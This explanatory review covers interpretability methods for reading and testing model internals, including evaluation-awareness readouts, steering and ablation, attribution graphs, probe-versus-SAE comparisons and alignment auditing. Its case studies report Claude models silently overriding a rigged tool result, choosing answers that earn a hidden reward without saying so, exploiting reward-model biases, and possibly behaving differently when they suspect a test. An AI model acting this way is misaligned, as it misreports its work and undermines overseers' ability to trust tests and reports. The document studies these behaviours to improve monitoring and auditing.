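Safety tests rely on a model behaving as it would in real use, so developers want to know when it suspects a test, even if it doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

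Because nobody can check the readout against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the readout changed accordingly. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies, produced an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether the explanation indicated that the model was aware of being tested. They flagged the transcript if at least one explanation did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

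The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. The flagged share was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the noise floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a share slightly above 5% on any one evaluation could be noise, and the evidence comes from the pattern across evaluations.

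The researchers next tested the readout by steering the model. They subtracted the activations for a matched prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested, and added the resulting vector at every layer. Adding the vector raised the flagged share on all six evaluations and subtracting it lowered the share on all six, including two knowledge tests on which the model never wrote about being tested. The readout therefore responds to this vector. But the NLA reads one of the layers to which the researchers added it, so the flagged share could have risen even if the vector had no effect on what the model believed.

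Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The flagged share was the same or lower on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise. This is the better of the two tests because no one edited the activations.

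However, the rewriting also removed the benchmark format, so a readout that responded to format would give similar results. The judge made a fine distinction, counting "consistent with swebench task format" (SWE-bench is a coding benchmark) as awareness but not a remark that a question resembled an Indian chemistry exam. Recognising a familiar benchmark is a kind of evaluation awareness, but it differs from suspecting that someone is testing how the model behaves. Real traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get past safeguards was a better control for the alignment evaluations because it resembles them more closely. The share flagged for evaluation awareness was low there too, though not zero.

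It would be simpler to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but its answer could be dishonest or based on new conclusions drawn from the whole transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less prone to drawing new conclusions because it receives only one activation at a time.

Together, the three comparisons support the claim that the readout tends to be higher when the model has more reason to suspect a test. They don't show that the readout is *calibrated*, meaning that a reading of 20% corresponds to a 20% belief. If beliefs of 10%, 50% and 90% produced readings of 2%, 20% and 60%, the readout would pass any test of whether it rises with belief, even though all three readings would be too low.

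The percentage also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently has a probability $q$ of showing awareness, the probability of flagging a transcript from $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, this is 10% for ten tokens, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200, although the model is the same in each case. Real explanations from one transcript aren't independent, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the choice of 50 is still arbitrary.

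The blackmail test shows that the readings can also be too low. The readout flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote about being tested. This was the only evaluation where the model did so in more than 5% of transcripts. The replies ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 could easily miss the passage where the model mentioned a test. Even the explanations for tokens next to such passages often showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readout only to compare evaluations or conditions, but differences in reply length could affect even those comparisons.

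## Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

A readout can pass every test in the previous section and still detect something that has no effect on the model's output. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change its activations while it runs and check whether the output changes. They do this in three main ways. In the formulas, $w$ is a direction of length 1.

- *Steering* adds a chosen amount of the direction: $h' = h + \alpha w$.
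- *Removal* subtracts however much of the direction the activation contains: $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
- *Swapping*, or *activation patching*, puts an activation recorded on prompt A in place of the corresponding one on prompt B. Researchers can replace the whole vector or only its component along one direction: $h_B' = h_B + (w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B)\,w$.

If steering changes the output, the direction can change the model's behaviour, but the model may not have relied on it beforehand, because steering adds something that wasn't in the activation. Removal tests reliance directly by checking whether the output changes when the component is gone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats swapping as a test of sufficiency, meaning whether the information carried over from another prompt is enough to produce that prompt's behaviour. A swap also partly tests reliance, because the new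 value replaces the one the model would otherwise have used.

### How a large push can mislead

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of an activation is above 0.5, and the second entry has no effect. Both entries are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A probe with the direction (0.1, 0.995) detects harmful requests perfectly, although it depends almost entirely on the second entry. The table shows the effects of intervening along this direction.

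| Intervention | Activation before | Activation after | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, $\alpha = 1$ | (0, 0) | (0.10, 1.00) | No, as before |
| Steering, $\alpha = 10$ | (0, 0) | (1.00, 9.95) | Yes, a change |
| Removal | (1, 1) | (0.89, −0.09) | Yes, as before |
| Swapping in the component from a harmful request | (0, 0) | (0.11, 1.09) | No, as before |

The large push works because a tenth of it falls on the entry that makes the model refuse. Anyone who tried only that push would conclude that the probe had found the cause of refusal. The push also raises the second entry to about ten times its normal maximum, and in a real model an activation that far outside the usual range could change the output unpredictably.

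Smaller pushes reduce this risk. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They averaged the activations from 25 high-confidence answers and from 25 low-confidence answers, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to 3% of the typical activation length. Adding between half and twice this vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

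However, the vector probably carries an inclination to abstain as well as confidence, and that inclination could have changed the abstention rate by itself. The researchers selected the answers by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, and the probability for abstaining averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the other. This problem doesn't affect a separate result, in which confidence that the researchers measured before offering the option to abstain predicted which questions the model would later decline. That effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested.

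Steering in a random direction is a useful control. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. They compared this with a random direction, scaled to have the same effect on the models' predictions for unrelated sentences. For wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering towards "unknown" raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while the random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Stronger steering in a random direction also affected these uncertain answers much more than confident ones, so some of the apparent effect of a meaningful direction can come from disturbing answers that were already unstable.

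Swapping can mislead even though it uses amounts that occur in real prompts. Suppose an activation has two entries. A concept sets the first, which has no effect on later layers. The second would affect them, but it is 0 in all ordinary text. Swapping the amount along the diagonal direction from (1, 0) into (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). The output may then change because the second entry is no longer 0, even though that entry plays no part in the model's normal processing. Swapping the whole activation avoids this, but it also copies everything else the activation contains.

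### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Linear probes and differences of means detected concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. To test steering, a language model rated each reply on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, the difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Both scores are low, partly because a reply that fails completely on any of the three criteria scores 0.

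Sadeghi and Becker examined the directions in between. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and the matrix $\Sigma_W$ records how activations vary within each class, their directions are

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

A large $\lambda$ gives almost exactly the difference of means. A smaller one gives a better detector, because it turns the direction away from entries that vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was.

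For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, it steered about as well. Pushing on entries that the detector uses only to cancel noise is wasted or disruptive.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in a company preprint, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked a small Gemma model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two groups perfectly. They expected that adding the difference between the mean activations for the two groups would make the model more cautious, but it refused less and invented more answers.

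The same preprint describes a behaviour that one direction could both detect and change. The model normally puts code-block markers around JSON data. A direction taken from its output weights detected this choice, and adding a small amount of it in the last six of 26 layers removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions did. Swapping in activations from a run without markers also removed them in all ten attempts. The swap is weaker evidence about the format direction, because it replaced the activations entirely, and activations that late in the model largely determine the next token.

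### Removing information

Refusal is the best-known example of a concept that can be removed from a model. According to Galeone and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, separates the two kinds of prompt, and that removing it stops models from refusing. The removal showed that the models needed this direction to refuse, which steering alone couldn't have shown.

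Elazar and colleagues had introduced a general version of the test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). To check whether a model uses grammatical information to predict words, for example, a researcher would ask four questions, as set out in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025):

1. Can a probe recover the information?
2. Does word prediction get worse after the information is removed?
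3. Does it get worse than after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does adding the information back bring performance close to its original level?

The effect of removing information varied widely among properties that probes could detect. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly. Removing information about grammatical relations between words lowered this accuracy by 87.0 percentage points, removing coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32.2, and removing named-entity categories (people, places and so on) lowered it by 10.8. For two other properties, accuracy stayed at about 94%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that later parts of the network use the information.

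The largest drops need to be compared with the random control in the third step. Removing a property with many categories can mean deleting many directions, and deleting that much of an activation will damage predictions regardless of what the deleted part encoded.

Removal can also be incomplete. In the earlier example, the first entry contained the concept plus noise, and the second contained only the same noise. Removing the logistic-regression direction, (1, −1), makes both entries equal to the noise plus half the concept, so some information about the concept survives. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only the noise.

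To deal with this, the original method trains a new probe after each removal and deletes that probe's direction too, until no probe succeeds. This can delete much more than the concept. The 2025 paper instead proposes *mean projection*, which removes the direction between the class means, and LEACE, which calculates in one step what to remove so that linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept. According to the paper, these should remove the target information more precisely.

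### Building an attribution graph

Removing a direction can show that it matters, but not how the model computes it or what happens to it afterwards. An *attribution graph* is a map of how a model's components contribute to one number on one prompt, usually the score of the next token. Researchers build it in five steps, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, describe in detail:

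1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Its latents are sparse, like those of a sparse autoencoder, but they reproduce the output of each layer's neurons instead of reconstructing an activation. A latent from one layer can contribute to that layer's output and to those of later layers.
2. They run the prompt and record which latents are active at each token.
3. They hold the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for this prompt. The remaining connections are linear, so contributions along different paths simply add up.
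4. They compute the direct effect of each latent on every later latent and on the target score.
5. They discard weak parts of the graph, keeping the latents that together account for 80% of the effect on the target and the connections that account for 95% of what remains.

The effect in the fourth step is

$$a = \sum_s f_s\, J_s\, g$$

where $f_s$ is the vector that the earlier latent adds at layer $s$, $J_s$ describes how a small change there carries forward through the fixed connections, and $g$ is the vector that determines when the later latent fires. If a latent adds (2, 0) at a single layer, the connections halve every entry, and $g$ is (1, 1), then the effect is 1.

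### A tool that returns the wrong answer

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one conversation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

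Explanations from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and they contributed more to its final answer than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

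Some of the explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive the user.

The graph is better evidence of how the model arrived at 491 than the explanations are, because it estimates contributions to the output. But these are still estimates, and a direct test would be to remove the "ends with 91" latents and check whether the model then reports 492. The graph also can't show why the model gave its own answer more attention than the tool's, because the method holds attention fixed.

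### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

NLAs make another kind of intervention possible, because the reconstructor can turn edited text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, where the explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference $\Delta$. At the end of the first line only, they changed the model's activation to

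$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". It once wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were barely coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

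This shows that the difference vector can change the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the model had planned the original rhyme, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the vector may have just made that word more likely.

The researchers' second case avoids this problem. While auditing another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had found explanations in which the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would score its work. To study this in Opus 4.6, the researchers asked it for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent. When the line was included, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did mention that even numbers earned one.

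The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for one token of the instructions, and added the resulting vector only at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every reply was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the vector is unlikely to have promoted them directly. This supports the claim that the model was using the information about the reward. It is less clear that the model now represented a penalty, because it also gives an odd number when there is no reward.

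Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward changed how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is therefore evidence about one artificial situation, not about how Opus 4.6 generally responds to rewards.

### Circuits behind a probe's score

An attribution graph can end at a probe's score instead of a token. Palit and colleagues built such graphs for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B to find out which latents make a concept detectable, and compared each with an ordinary graph for the next token on the same prompt. They then removed the latents that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts on which the next token changed.

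| Concept | Original score | Probe-only latents removed | Token-only latents removed | Shared latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the next token are separable computations. Removing the latents confirms that those identified using the graphs affect their targets. But the clean separation in the third and fourth columns comes partly from how the researchers chose the latents, since they put any latent with a large effect on both targets into the shared group.

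For every concept except sentiment, however, removing the shared latents changed the probe's score more than removing the probe-only latents did, and it also changed the next token on 17% to 67% of prompts. Much of what these probes detect therefore depends on latents that the model also uses to choose its next token. The test covers only that one token, so the probe-only latents could still affect later tokens.

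The graphs also help show what a probe responds to. The toxicity probe's score depended heavily on two latents in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for strong swear words and slurs. The most informative latent for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than sentiment. Another latent appeared in 71 of the graphs for reasoning questions and none of those for simple recall, but it fires on phrases that offer a choice, such as "formal or casual". The probes therefore seem to rely partly on vocabulary and question format.

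Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of its graph, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They never trained and tested on the same concept at the same layer, but the training data could include neighbouring layers for the tested concept. From the early-middle layers onward, the graphs of neighbouring layers overlap by about 90%, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would work for a new concept.

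### What the graphs leave out

If the transcoder merges two concepts into one latent or misses a concept, the graph built from it will too. Discarding weak latents can hide a computation that depends on many small contributions. A graph for one prompt may also not apply to another.

Holding parts of the model fixed makes the calculation possible but limits what it can predict. Removing a latent from the real model may change where later layers attend, so the effect may be quite different from the estimate. This is one reason to check a graph's estimates by removing latents from the real model. Few groups can build such graphs for large models, because training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of compute.

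### When an intervention changes nothing

A model may still be using a concept even if an intervention on it has no effect, because the model may carry the information in more than one place. Suppose that two entries both record whether a request is harmful, and the model refuses if either is above 0.5. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the refusals. Galeone and colleagues found that deleting the 500 neurons that best distinguished real from invented places had no effect on the model's behaviour. The information could have been in the remaining neurons or in other layers.

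The intervention may also be in the wrong place. In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the "mouse" explanation, instead of adding the difference. The replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure in Opus 4.6 could mean that the plan matters most at another layer, that it is spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

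A negative result is more convincing if a newly trained probe can no longer recover the concept after the removal, and if the same procedure changes behaviour in a case where researchers already know the model uses a concept. The bracket-sequence models described earlier show why the first check matters. Deleting the probes' directions had little effect, which is good evidence that the models didn't need those directions. It is weaker evidence that they didn't use nesting depth, because they could also have represented it in another form.

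## Comparing readouts with and without labelled units

How useful labelled units are depends on the task. Someone who already knows which concept to look for needs an accurate detector, and probes have usually been at least as good at detection as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are more useful for discovery, as when an auditor searches for hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for, and for explanation, as when an engineer wants to know what set off a monitor's alarm. Other methods often match or beat SAEs at these tasks too.

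### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They read the last token's activation at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

To build a detector from an SAE, they ran each activation through it and ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes:

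$$\left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} f_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0} f_{ij}\right|$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on example $j$, $y_j$ is the training label, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the examples in each class. The researchers kept the top 16 or 128 latents and fitted logistic regression on only those. They expected these *SAE probes* to do well when training data were poor, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit accidental patterns. They compared them with five kinds of ordinary probe on the whole activation, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

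Comparing methods by their best test scores would favour whichever method had more versions. The researchers therefore used scores on separate validation examples to pick one probe per dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test results. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them did not help under harder conditions either.

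| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong training labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Shifted test data | Translated or otherwise altered test examples, eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

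In one of the shifted tasks, the probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on French ones. A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one, although its label did not indicate this limit.

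Kantamneni and colleagues don't judge SAEs in general by this result. Even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might help a probe only a little, since logistic regression can already find most useful directions from examples.

### How much of the difference is pooling?

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of only its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni's team added an attention-weighted probe, which also uses every token, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

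Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for SAE latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested an earlier version of GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, factual errors in the model's own answers, and positive film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's maximum over the text and trained a classifier on the 1,000 latents that differed most between classes. This classifier generally beat a last-token probe on the raw activations, and for harassment, with plenty of training data, ten latents were enough to be competitive. With few training examples, the classifier did worse than the probe on film reviews, probably because the last token already summarises the review and the other tokens mostly add noise.

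The comparison didn't include an attention-weighted probe, so some of the advantage may again come from reading more tokens. Taking the maximum of each entry of the raw activations across tokens didn't help, because the maximums can come from different tokens. For example, if the concept's score is the first entry minus the second, subtracting the two maximums may give a score that no token has.

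| Text | Activations of its two tokens | Scores of the two tokens | Maximum of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 and −2 | (2, 2) |
| Without the concept | (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (2, 2) |

Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens gives the same result for both texts. Scoring each token first and then taking the maximum gives them different scores, 2 and 0. The maximum is useful with an SAE because its encoder has already scored each token along many directions, but a probe can also score each token along its single direction before taking the maximum.

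In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested that approach on images and text. They scored each token along a concept's direction and used the highest score to decide whether the concept was present. The table gives some of the F1 scores for linear probes on a Llama model that accepts images and text. The "summary token" is meant to represent the whole input.

| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
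|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

They explain the result by the way attention can amplify high scores. Consider an attention head that attends to tokens carrying a concept and writes the same concept back. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, the head changes it to

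$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the effect. Take a text of 100 tokens in which 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and set both constants to 1. The scores become about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.57, while the gap below them grows only to 1.13. After several such steps a few tokens stand far above the rest, although many other tokens that belong to the concept still look like background. Detection worked best for most concepts when the threshold let through only the top 5–10% of the scores from tokens that belong to the concept.

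The results for SAE latents hardly depended on how much of this top end the threshold included. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity training had already removed the weak activations. If so, a high threshold gives an ordinary probe much of the noise reduction that an SAE provides. Using the maximum is still risky on very long inputs because stray high scores cause false alarms, as they did in the Gemini tests.

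Tillman and Mossing preferred *prompted probing* to using either kind of probe on its own. In this method, the monitor adds a question to the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and a probe reads the activation at the end of the question. The question prompts the model to collect the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing needed the fewest training examples and still worked well when the language or the conversation format changed. SAE probes matched it when examples were plentiful, but in two of the four tests on changed data they generalised worse than a plain last-token probe. Combining prompted probing with SAE probes added little.

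Prompted probing requires running the model over the text again, which loses the main computational saving of activation monitoring. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide the relevant information, whereas a plain probe adds nothing to the input for the model to detect. For harassment and violence, a simpler option may be a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation, which they informally report did as well as their best readouts or slightly better.

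### When no single unit matches the concept

A physics model allows a sharper comparison because detector measurements and simulations provide known answers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers and estimates the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries.

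The researchers accepted a latent's label only if the latent still detected the concept on new events after they matched the two classes of events on five other properties, including pulse count and total light. The strongest latent to pass responded to bright events with little noise. Its AUROC was 0.91, falling to 0.79 under the strictest matching. A similar latent passed in three of four training runs. Most of the 1,024 latents corresponded to none of the tested concepts.

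A linear probe predicted the error in PolarBERT's direction estimate with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for this. Probes also recovered information about an event's shape that no latent isolated. The comparison favours probes, because a probe is trained on the answers and can combine all 256 numbers, while a latent is trained without answers and tested alone. Still, the results show that failing to find a labelled unit is weak evidence that the information is absent. Similarly, no latent for depth in the detector passed at the last layer, but one at the second layer had an AUROC of 0.986.

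The named latents also led Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues to a better way of selecting events. Removing the bright-event latent raised the average direction error by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated latents (0.024), whereas replacing the whole summary with an average one moved the estimate by 56 degrees. The summary evidently contained information about the quality of an event that PolarBERT barely used to estimate direction. The researchers therefore trained a second output to predict the size of the error, and this one did depend on the quality latents. Keeping the fifth of events that it rated best gave a median error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. The latents gave them the idea for this output, but its accuracy comes from supervised training on the whole summary.

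The latent that mattered most for direction had no such clear label. Its average activation rose with brightness, but its activation didn't reliably distinguish bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero increased the error by 11 to 15 degrees. Someone who examined only the units with validated labels would have missed it.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An auditor can't train a probe without knowing what to train it on. To test methods for this situation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, which had learned to exploit 47 of the 52 reward-model biases in the documents about an invented Oxford study. The auditor is a language-model agent that questions the target, uses whatever tools it has, and submits a report. The report succeeds only if it establishes that the target knows it is exploiting known errors of reward models,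 so listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, isn't enough.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes earlier work in which agents passed this test. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the study, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents matter, or may not have them.

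For the 2026 rerun, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and gave it different combinations of tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding the SAE | Adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | Agents could identify the cause |
| Pretraining data only | No reliable help | No benefit, because search alone worked well |
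| All training data | No reliable help | Higher success rate |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the target to show one of its habits and ran the NLA on the reply. Some explanations described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the agents link the odd habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

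Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. This was because the documents about the study were in the pretraining data, and agents with full access mostly searched the later training data, where they expected the problem to be.

Several features of the test favoured the NLA. The researchers chose the layer where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't do. The later-layer results described earlier show that this choice mattered. The verbalizer's own weights may also have contained information about the study, which would weaken the result as evidence about reading activations, though an auditor may not care where a clue came from. The researchers also extended the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought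 the old rules undervalued. The change is reasonable, and they applied the same rules to every run, but it helps whichever tool produces such evidence in words.

Bazzani and Mossing later addressed the choice of layer by letting NLAs combine activations from several layers and tokens. This was one of a set of changes that improved the NLAs' scores on auditing tasks, including detecting whether a hint had misled the model and whether the model had made something up without saying so.

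A single target is also a narrow test. Anthropic's AuditBench is broader, with 56 models that have implanted hidden behaviours and an agent to audit them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that rely only on a model's written output. Models trained on synthetic documents, as the Haiku model partly was, were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

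SAEs have done better at finding unexpected patterns in large collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) represents each document by its SAE latents and compares collections by which latents are active. Comparing the replies of ten leading models this way showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than the other nine. The method found larger differences than language models did when used to search for them, at between a half and an eighth of the cost, and it identified biases more reliably.

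The nature of the task probably explains much of this success. Once every document has gone through the SAE, checking hundreds of thousands of possible differences takes only counting, while a language model has to propose each difference and reread the texts. Clarifying a question is also common enough in ordinary text for an SAE to learn a latent for it, unlike the idea connecting the Haiku model's habits.

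### Explaining what set off a detector

A probe's score doesn't show why the probe detected a concept, but labelled latents can suggest a reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so the researchers checked how the texts ended. ChatGPT's texts ended with a full stop more often than people's, which more often ended with a space. A probe that read the last token could score well by detecting this accidental difference in the dataset.

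They then found that they could have discovered the problem without an SAE. When they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were on punctuation. Anyone can examine a probe this way, just as researchers examine a latent before labelling it. Latents are more convenient because public catalogues already hold their labels and examples. Latents can also separate cues that a probe combines. If a probe responded strongly to punctuation and weakly to formal wording, for example, its highest-scoring tokens might reveal only the punctuation.

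Latents can expose wrong training labels too. In CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences that activated it but were labelled grammatical did contain mistakes. Three language models classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been too strict.

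On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than an ordinary probe did. This makes sense, because the latent's direction was learned without the faulty labels, which the probe had learned to reproduce. But the two had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. For instance, if it was 20 percentage points better on the disputed quarter, it would have to be nearly 7 points worse on the rest. Ordinary logistic regression also found many of the mislabelled sentences.

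An explanation based on unit labels will be wrong if the labels are wrong. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An engineer who relied on the label would have concluded that the latent was responding to scientists. Reading the passages that activate a latent takes longer but avoids this mistake.

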